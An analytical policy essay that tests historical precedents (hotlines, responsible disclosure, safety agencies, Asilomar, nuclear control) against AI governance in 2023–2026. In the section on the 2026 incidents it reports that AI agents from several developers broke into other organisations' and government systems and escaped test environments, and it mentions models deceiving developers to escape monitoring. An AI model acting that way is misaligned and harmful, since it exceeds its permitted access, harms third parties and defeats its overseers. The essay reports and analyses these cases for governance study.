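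A hotline between the United States and China needs more than a working connection, because Chinese officials have used silence to show displeasure. logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that they did not answer calls after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. China also left the two countries' defence line dormant during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Callers have to give 48 hours' notice to use that line, which is much too slow for an incident involving software.

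Other channels have lasted. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some use in them. So far, the September agreement clearly meets only the last of these conditions. The accounts named a month for the next exchange but no schedule after that, and the subject, "risks and benefits", is very broad.

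As of 11 November officials were still building the channel. Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries were establishing a direct line for prompt warnings about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, cites the official text of the speech and specifies that each country would notify the other about incidents involving its own models. That is narrower than the list in techletters, which also covers a third party using another country's model to fake an attack.

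The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November added promises but few details. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent reported an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but it appeared in no written statement. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that no further details had followed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Voluntary measures are supposed to be useful when a treaty is unlikely.

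The channel also needs information from companies, because most serious AI incidents will probably begin inside one. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the leading laboratories in both countries do not provide this information. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and two bills that would have helped have stalled in Congress. China's government has more authority over its companies, but several agencies share the supervision of AI. Each government may therefore not receive the warnings that it in effect promised to pass on under the September agreement.

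This problem is more serious than it was for hacking in 2015, when a government knew, or could find out, what its own hackers had done. If an American company's AI agents entered a Chinese network by accident, Washington might learn of it from Beijing. Citing OpenAI's runaway agents, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in a piece quoted in the same AFP report, that it was unclear how either government could assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way.

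As of early December, neither government had announced that the channel was open. Relations had also become more difficult. American agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, and Beijing called the warning a smear (Associated Press, 1 December, carried by WPXI as *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

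As expected, rivals agreed on confidence-building measures, namely a dialogue and a channel. Whether these affect behaviour has not yet been tested. The 2015 cyber hotline took eleven months to start, so it would be fair to wait until August 2027 before calling the new channel a failure. If officials had not opened it by then, or if one side ignored a call during a serious incident, that would count against the expectation much more than the delay so far.

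### Releasing dangerous models

Norms can also develop among companies, and AI developers borrowed one from cybersecurity about what to publish. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, allows some time for a repair, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. Security specialists call this responsible or coordinated disclosure. It gives users a chance to protect themselves before criminals learn of the flaw, and the prospect of publication gives the maker a reason to hurry. One of the eleven UN norms of 2015 is to encourage this practice.

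*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) suggested that AI researchers consider procedures like responsible disclosure in computer security and rethink their habit of publishing everything. OpenAI tried the idea in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text with plausible paragraphs. Fearing that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam or impersonations, OpenAI withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version and released one less than a tenth of that size. It called this decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

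OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent Brown University graduates had already published their own copy of the full model in August, after training it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Staged release had therefore delayed public access to such a model by about six months. It is hard to say whether the delay mattered, since a model of that quality turned out to pose little danger.

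In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publishing knowledge helps people who want to cause harm more than it helps people who want to prevent it. The answer depends on whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on whether defenders can find a remedy and how easily it reaches everyone who needs it.

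Disclosing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because attackers may already know of it, the maker can usually write a repair, and an update can reach millions of computers. A model that writes convincing lies exploits weaknesses in how people judge what they read, which no company can fix with an update. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that AI researchers should not simply adopt the security community's norm in favour of disclosure, since publication might help attackers more in AI than in software.

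Their reasoning bears on the models of 2026. The main fear about Anthropic's Mythos models was that they could find and exploit software flaws, the kind of problem responsible disclosure was designed for. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave an early version, Mythos Preview, to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software instead of the public, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own products before other people had similar tools. GPT-2's staged release had given researchers time to think about misuse, but Glasswing gave defenders a specific task.

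OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capability under its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. The public could use a version that refused advanced cyber requests. Two competing companies had thus settled on much the same practice within about five months.

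| | GPT-2, 2019 | Strongest cyber-capable models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Fake news, spam and impersonation | Discovery and use of software flaws |
| Who got access first | Anyone, to a smaller model; a few research partners, to larger ones | Selected companies and testers |
| What defenders could do meanwhile | Study misuse and ways to detect generated text | Repair the flaws |
| What the public got | The full model after nine months | Versions with safeguards |

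The comparison favours 2026 practice, but Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions help to identify a problem defenders still face. After a flaw is found, somebody has to write the fix and every operator has to install it. Hospitals, factories and local governments often run old software that nobody updates. If a model finds flaws faster than people can fix them, limited access gives the large companies taking part a head start and does much less for everyone else.

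How long the head start lasts depends on competitors. In May, Epoch AI measured a four-month lag for open-weight models, shorter than the six months it took to copy GPT-2. The Chinese companies behind most of the leading open-weight models have not joined the American companies in restricting access, and some American developers also release open models. The norm therefore covers the companies that already keep their models private.

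Keeping a model private protects trade secrets and lets a company charge for access, so OpenAI and Anthropic had a commercial reason not to publish weights long before cyber risk became serious. Project Glasswing is better evidence of restraint, because limiting who can buy a finished model costs a company sales. Some of the later restrictions were hardly voluntary, since they followed Washington's June order against Anthropic and its request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6.

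The expectation that developers would adopt shared norms held in part for model releases. Leading American developers adopted the norm of giving defenders access first, and it changed what they sold and to whom. The norm did not spread to developers of open-weight models. They could still adopt it later, but not for models they have already published.

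## Government safety bodies and voluntary restraint by developers

When OpenAI and Anthropic limited access to their strongest models in 2026, they relied mostly on their own judgement of the danger. Historical case studies suggested two other sources of safety. Allen and Chan's fourth lesson was that safety improves when a government creates a dedicated body with money, skilled staff and authority. Other writers concluded from the early history of genetic engineering that scientists can agree to hold back until governments have written rules.

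### Sandia, the FAA and the CDC

Allen and Chan's examples of effective safety bodies were the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and a department at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

Sandia set up its weapons safety department in 1968, after aircraft carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain and Greenland. Its engineers feared that a fire could damage a bomb's wiring and send power to the detonators. They designed a switch that blocks the power unless it receives a signal no accident could plausibly produce, and a second part that fails early in a fire and leaves the bomb inoperable. The first bomb with the full design entered service in 1977. The armed forces kept many older bombs through the 1980s, partly because they preferred to spend the money on new weapons. Sandia's engineers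 had a solution long before they could get it adopted, which illustrates why Allen and Chan counted authority among a safety body's resources.

Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, killing 128 people, and in August 1958 Congress created the FAA with the power to control the airspace, certify aircraft and ground them. The CDC, founded in 1946 to fight malaria, has less power over laboratories than the FAA has over airlines. It mainly advises them on how to handle dangerous germs, although laboratories holding the most dangerous ones must register with the federal government.

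Governments tend to create safety bodies just after accidents, when manufacturers and the public also want more safety. Aircraft were becoming more reliable in the 1950s anyway, as jet engines replaced piston engines. Some of the improvement that Allen and Chan credited to safety bodies might therefore have happened without them, and the study included no case without a safety body for comparison.

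The expectation would prove wrong for AI if a body with all three resources worked for some years while serious accidents kept increasing relative to use of the technology. Sandia's department needed nine years to get its first complete design into a bomb, so a test of a government AI safety body created in 2023 should wait until about 2032.

### The Asilomar conference

In 1974 biologists had just learned to move genes between organisms, and some planned to put tumour virus genes into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. That July, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. By most accounts, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched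 to the risk. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

The episode became the standard example of scientific self-restraint. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, invited AI researchers to Asilomar, where they drew up 23 principles. One was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

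Berg himself drew a narrower lesson from Asilomar in a 2008 essay for *Nature*. He advised publicly funded scientists to raise concerns early and work out rules with the public, and warned that it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research. The 1974 pause cost few people money, since Genentech, one of the first companies to use the new methods, was not founded until 1976. Companies develop frontier AI, so by Berg's reasoning Asilomar is a poor guide to it.

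People who applied the precedent from biology to AI expected the leading developers to accept limits together and keep them until binding rules replaced them. In biology, this happened after 23 months. Their expectation would prove wrong if developers dropped their limits under competitive pressure before governments had written the rules.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025 Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told MPs that its new name, the AI Security Institute (AISI), better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

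AISI is the best funded of the government AI safety institutes. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which would make AISI's roughly $80 million. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Narayan (2025) told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025.

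AISI tests models only with their developers' consent, which it had trouble getting early on. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that a parliamentary committee had found the institute unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to such tests at Bletchley. The government elected in 2024 then promised binding rules for the most powerful models and a legal basis for the institute, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026 MPs found that Britain still had no law on frontier AI.

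The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's research but notes that the institute "is not a regulator". The committee identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, halt its release or require incident reports. It also notes that voluntary cooperation does not settle what happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

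AISI has still affected products. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute's testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had made changes in response. This is OpenAI's own account, and companies are more likely to publicise faults they have fixed than ones they have not.

The institute also has influence inside government. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, and he cited a letter from AISI as evidence. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI had the prime minister's attention, whereas Sandia's engineers took years to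 get the attention of generals. However, AISI could not order a company to do anything.

### The American centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, also in November 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had used safety as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he made the centre the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. Its work narrowed to demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it was also to assess foreign AI systems.

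The centre could do useful work with its small budget. In 2025 its staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

The administration hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, Stanciuc (2026) reported in July in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. AP found in November that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, which members of Congress had asked about in August. By then its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

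The White House meanwhile took a larger part in running the centre. Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it, and in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. AP later wrote that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

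Critics told AP they feared politics might influence or suppress the centre's findings, while others thought closeness to the president might bring it more prominence and money. Allen and Chan's criteria partly support the second view, since a safety body needs powerful allies to win arguments inside government. But it also needs to be able to report bad news, and when CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it still reports bad news.

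In June, the US Commerce Department used export control law to cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The office that applies that law is separate from the department's model testers.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024 to enforce the part of the AI Act that covers general-purpose models. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though only some worked on the safety of the strongest models. The duties on developers took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

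Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate its models, order it to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual sales or 15 million euros, whichever is greater. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must also assess those risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

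The office had an effect before it could fine anyone. In July 2025, independent experts published a code of practice, overseen by the office, that explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The signatures are better evidence of the office's authority than of safety, because signing gave companies more trust from officials once enforcement began, and the code was largely a more detailed version of policies they already had.

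| | Money or staff | Legal authority | A documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year, with £120 million more promised | None over developers | OpenAI changed its safeguards after receiving more than a dozen reports |
| American centre, now CAISSI | $10 million a year | None over developers | OpenAI fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand information, restrict models and seek fines since August 2026 | Most leading Western developers signed its code of practice |

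Only the EU AI Office comes close to having the three resources that Allen and Chan described, and by early December 2026 it had held its full powers for four months, so their lesson is not yet tested. It was already easy to guess in 2017 that well-funded safety bodies help. Allen and Chan added an emphasis on authority, which Britain and the United States did not give their institutes.

### Laws in three American states

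Several American states wrote rules while Congress did not. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

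New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois first regulated particular uses of AI. Since January 2026 it has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and a 2025 law bans companies from offering AI as a substitute for a licensed therapist. These laws may not all survive, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI.

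California's definition of a critical incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if this shows a greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report an AI agent that broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody, although several such incidents happened in the law's first year.

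### Pledges to pause

The closest AI equivalent to Asilomar's rules was a set of documents the companies wrote for themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked a model's abilities to the precautions it would require. If tests showed, for example, that a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. It promised to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, the same month that 16 companies made safety commitments in Seoul.

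In a few respects, these frameworks went further than the biologists had. They addressed dangers that did not yet exist and set out in advance what would trigger a response. But each company wrote its own framework, chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that dropped the promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, it would leave the field to less careful ones. In April 2025 OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

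Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a single company, but it shows why Asilomar is a flawed model for AI. Berg's letter worked because nearly every laboratory stopped at once, so no one lost ground by complying. AI companies' rivals always press ahead, so a pledge that lapses when they do cannot restrain the industry. California's law does not prevent companies from revising their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

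### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026, four leading developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases.

| Made public | Developer | Outcome | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Hugging Face detected an intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents |
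| 30 July | Anthropic | Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| 5 August | Meta | Break-in at one company | Meta said that an error during security testing had given the model internet access |
| 18 September | Google | Break-ins at three companies the previous May | Google disclosed them after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal* |

According to AFP, it also emerged in September that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. KTVU's list also includes attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government site. The research lab Transluce found that these attempts resembled earlier ones by OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute them to the company. Nobody appears to have been hurt in any of these cases.

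Two companies then held back some of their own work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September OpenAI went further and suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. News agencies disagreed about which incident prompted the suspension. OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

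These pauses were real and probably expensive, but they differed from the biologists' pause in 1974. The biologists stopped before anything had gone wrong, whereas the AI companies stopped after their systems had entered other people's computers. Each AI company also acted alone, deciding for itself which work to stop and when to resume.

Anthropic came nearer to the precedent on 30 November, when it postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company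 will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. This wait is meant to slow the process by which AI systems improve their successors.

Amodei considered the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. It may have hurt Anthropic less than that suggests. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares, listed eleven days earlier, rose on the news. If investors reward caution, competition may weaken restraint less than Anthropic assumed in February, although one day's trading is weak evidence. Nolan also noted growing criticism of the company from AI safety advocates, which gave it another reason to show restraint.

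The Asilomar expectation held in part. Developers did restrain themselves without a legal order. But they were also expected to act together and keep their limits until rules arrived, and that part failed when Anthropic withdrew its pledge before the United States had a federal rule to replace it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the accord came with an executive order, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating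 them.

The accord draws on corporate financial oversight, in which internal controls catch errors, an outside auditor examines the controls, and a board committee reviews the result. The law requires large public companies to hire auditors, sets standards for the auditors' work and punishes false accounts, but no comparable law backed the accord when the companies signed it.

The accord did acquire deadlines. On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed that each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate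 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need to develop standards for auditing safety controls. The companies may therefore hire auditors before anyone has agreed on what the auditors should check.

The companies will also choose and presumably pay the auditors. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of checks like this. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the aircraft's safety certification, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

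Unlike the companies' separate frameworks, the accord binds rivals to similar measures at the same time, which removes some of the competitive pressure that undid Anthropic's pledge. However, it covers auditing and control, and does not require anyone to stop training a model that fails an audit. The verdict on the Asilomar expectation could improve if the companies keep to the accord and Congress or a regulator turns it into law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. The biologists' 23 months, counted from the accord, would end in August 2028.

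### Accidents and regulation

Aviation law has often followed crashes. An airliner crash that killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935 led to investigations and then a new federal aviation law in 1938, and the Grand Canyon collision led to the creation of the FAA. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* describes a similar pattern across industries, in which innovators make the rules until those rules begin to harm the public, and then governments step in.

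This pattern has begun to appear in AI. The companies signed the accord within eleven weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face. *Guardrails for growth*, published by a committee of MPs in November, cited AI agents that had escaped from test environments and entered government systems as a reason for Britain to legislate. Another group of MPs had questioned the AI minister about the OpenAI agents in September, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

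Some companies asked for regulation too. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September. Amodei's November essay proposed compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed firms, and would let regulators block a model's training or release. Aircraft manufacturers similarly supported the first federal aviation law in 1926, partly because passengers were afraid to fly. Large AI companies may also have noticed that strict testing rules would be harder for smaller competitors to afford.

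In other ways AI has departed from the aviation pattern. The EU and California passed their main AI laws before any of the 2026 incidents, acting on predictions of harm. The American federal government, which had the most leverage over the companies involved, responded with a voluntary agreement. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

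One reason for the difference may be that plane crashes are public and kill people. The break-ins of 2026 caused no known deaths, and outsiders often learned of them only when a company chose to disclose them. Google's became public four months late, after a newspaper asked. Aviation also has a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, that investigates accidents and publishes its findings whether or not airlines cooperate. The United States had no equivalent for AI with legal powers.

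It is too early to say that the aviation pattern has failed. Congress created the FAA 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision, and the same period after the Hugging Face break-in would end in September 2028. If there are further incidents and Congress has still passed no binding law on frontier AI safety by then, the aviation comparison would look wrong for the United States, where it matters most.

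### Whether AI became safer

No evidence so far shows whether safety bodies or voluntary pauses made AI safer. The 2026 incidents came after three years of government testing, but they do not establish that the testing failed. The models were much more capable than those of 2023, more people were using them as agents that act on their own, and companies were looking harder for break-ins after July. Any of these changes would increase the number of reported incidents even if each system had become safer.

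The British and American institutes also did much of their work on risks that have not materialised, such as AI helping people make biological weapons. As with Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons, it is therefore hard to tell whether the work prevented harm. Testers did find weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards, which shows that the work had some value, but nobody knows whether anyone would have exploited them.

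Judging whether the new bodies have made a difference would require an incident rate. Airlines report both their accidents and how much they fly, so investigators can tell whether flying has become safer even as traffic grows. For AI, Anthropic's July review provides one of the few public figures that come close. It found break-ins at three organisations in 141,000 test runs, but it covered only one company's tests over a limited period and may have missed some incidents. If every developer had to count incidents in the same way each year and publish the number of runs, people could compare 2027 with 2026 and begin to see any effect.

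## Why some lessons held and others failed, and what follows for case studies

Each of the six expectations combined several claims, and in each case some held and others failed. The table therefore lists the claims separately.

| Expectation | Verdict | What held | What failed | What is still open, and until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government leadership | Held in part | Officials could withdraw a released model | Governments did not fund frontier AI, own it or buy most of it | Aschenbrenner's forecast of a US government project to build AGI, until the end of 2028 |
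| Arms control | Held on military use, not yet tested on managing the race | Armed forces adopted AI widely | The campaigners' rival hope of a ban before autonomous weapons spread | Whether states can manage the race, until 2035 |
| International control | Held on the outcome, not yet tested on the cause | States gave no international body authority over frontier AI | Nothing so far | Whether a leading power would propose such control, until about a year after a disaster as alarming as Hiroshima |
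| Input control | Held in part | Washington limited China's supply of advanced chips, and American companies kept their lead | Chinese companies still built models within months of the best | The effect of the November 2026 rule on rented chips, with no date set |
| Norm building | Held in part | Governments adopted voluntary norms and agreed on an incident channel, and leading American developers gave defenders early access to dangerous models | Developers of open-weight models did not adopt that practice | Whether the channel opens, until August 2027, and whether military norms spread and change behaviour, until 2032 |
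| Safety bodies | Not yet tested | Developers restrained themselves without a legal order, as at Asilomar | They did not act together or keep their pledges until rules arrived | Whether well-resourced government bodies make AI safer, until about 2032 |

The clearest successes were the predictions that military AI would spread and that there would be no international agency, but anyone who followed the news closely would have predicted both. Riskier predictions, such as the claim that control of chips would decide who builds frontier AI, held in part or remain open.

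Allen and Chan's five lessons have a similar record. Some governments did enact extraordinary measures, though only just. The US government both promoted and restrained trade in a dual-use technology, as almost any government would have. Half of the lesson on arms races has been confirmed, while the other half and the lesson on safety bodies remain open. The lesson about the changing American interest fits the race to build the strongest models better than it fits the market for using them.

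This record has four main explanations. AI may differ too much from earlier technologies. Prediction may never have been the main purpose of historical comparison. Politics may have changed while the technology stayed much the same. Or it may be too early to judge. More than one of these can be true, but they lead to different advice. Someone who thinks AI is too different would tell researchers to stop looking for models in nuclear history, while someone who thinks it is too early to judge would tell them to wait.

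### AI breaks precedent

Much of the opposition to nuclear models for AI came from people who knew the nuclear field. According to CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, industry leaders such as Altman supported the 2023 proposal for an AI version of the IAEA, as did some AI specialists, but several nuclear experts advised against it. Afina and Lewis argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that the parallel was distorting the debate about regulation.

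Divyansh Kaushik and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists opposed a Manhattan Project for AI. Observer Research Foundation's *The Manhattan Project for AI is a bad idea*, which cites them, argues that governments have no monopoly on AI and so cannot develop it responsibly alone. It adds that the comparison encourages officials to bring back nuclear-age secrecy.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts from the fact that a country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so inspectors can check for those steps. The United States relies on this distinction in its arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. AI has no comparable step to forbid, since a system that helps chemists design drugs could also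 help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is somewhat blurred, because France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to run its power stations, and the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for weapons. But inspectors can at least measure how far a country has gone towards making weapons material.

Klyman and Piliero also point to who develops AI and how easily it spreads. In 2023 companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two. Once a developer publishes a model, others can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little further training on harmful data. Klyman and Piliero concede one important similarity, that both technologies need a scarce physical input.

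This explanation fits the failures on money and ownership well, and also the mixed result on chips. Klyman and Piliero expected controls on computing power to limit who could build advanced models, but not to stop models from spreading afterwards. CNAS had reached a similar view in 2018.

This explanation fits the diplomatic record less well. Verification would be very hard for AI, but negotiations on an international agency never got far enough for that difficulty to matter, because the United States rejected global rules altogether. In Geneva, a few determined governments used the consensus rule to block a binding mandate. The order against Anthropic is also some evidence against the view that governments cannot control private software, though it worked only because the two models ran on computers the company controlled.

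People who reject the nuclear comparison usually propose another. Klyman and Piliero preferred agreements that restrain behaviour, such as the Obama-Xi promise on hacking and the Incidents at Sea Agreement. They suggested that Washington and Beijing limit the use of AI in influence operations and notify each other of dangerous incidents or the start of large training runs. The two governments have since agreed on a channel for incidents, which partly supports this approach. But support for the voluntary declarations on military AI shrank, and chip controls, which resemble nuclear controls, had a more visible effect.

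*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposed the Apollo programme as a better model for a national AI project because it drew on the whole of society and was less narrowly focused. But the government paid for Apollo, as it did for the Manhattan Project, so Apollo fails the same test.

### Analogies had other uses

Hatz defends the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Her central finding was that its main uses, supplying concepts and warnings and widening the range of policies that people take seriously, do not require the two to be closely similar. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language studies that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain to advise on AI, and selected 43. She sorted them into four groups, covering the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rivals, international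 institutions and domestic safety regulation.

Hickey (2024) developed the concept of "distinguishability" from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of certain ranges. It describes how easily an inspector can tell what an agreement permits from what it forbids. The concept helps to explain the difficulty with autonomous weapons, even though no treaty on them exists.

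Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) widened the range of policies by reviving the 1946 idea of international control. They proposed a version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that would allow limited spread of advanced AI, regulate its use and share its benefits. O'Keefe (2024) modelled "Chips for Peace" on President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace programme. Participating countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share the gains and deny chips to countries that did not join.

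Hatz's defence is strongest for concepts, since nobody can refute a way of describing a problem. It is harder to extend to warnings, because they are predictions. Boudreaux and colleagues warned that rivals would not see a plan that locked in one country's lead as fair, and a rival that accepted such a plan would prove them wrong. Many of the reviewed studies also recommended institutions, and anyone who recommends copying the IAEA assumes that the copy would work.

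The review left out works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case in enough depth. The sample therefore leans towards people who already thought nuclear history was worth studying.

It is unclear whether the nuclear comparison widened the debate usefully. Leaders of AI companies, the UN Secretary-General and a UN advisory body all discussed an international agency. In AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn argued that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Some evidence supports them, since the most developed binding rules on frontier AI in the West, those of the European Union, grew out of product safety law. But nobody has shown that work on a nuclear-style agency delayed those rules, and different people mostly did the two kinds of work.

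### Politics changed

AI remained mostly private, general-purpose software from 2023 to 2026, so these features cannot explain why American policy changed so much. The United States reversed its position on the UN resolutions about autonomous weapons, the REAIM texts and worldwide chip rationing. If the change of president explains these reversals, the lessons about norms and safety bodies were reasonable when researchers wrote them, but the conditions they depended on did not last.

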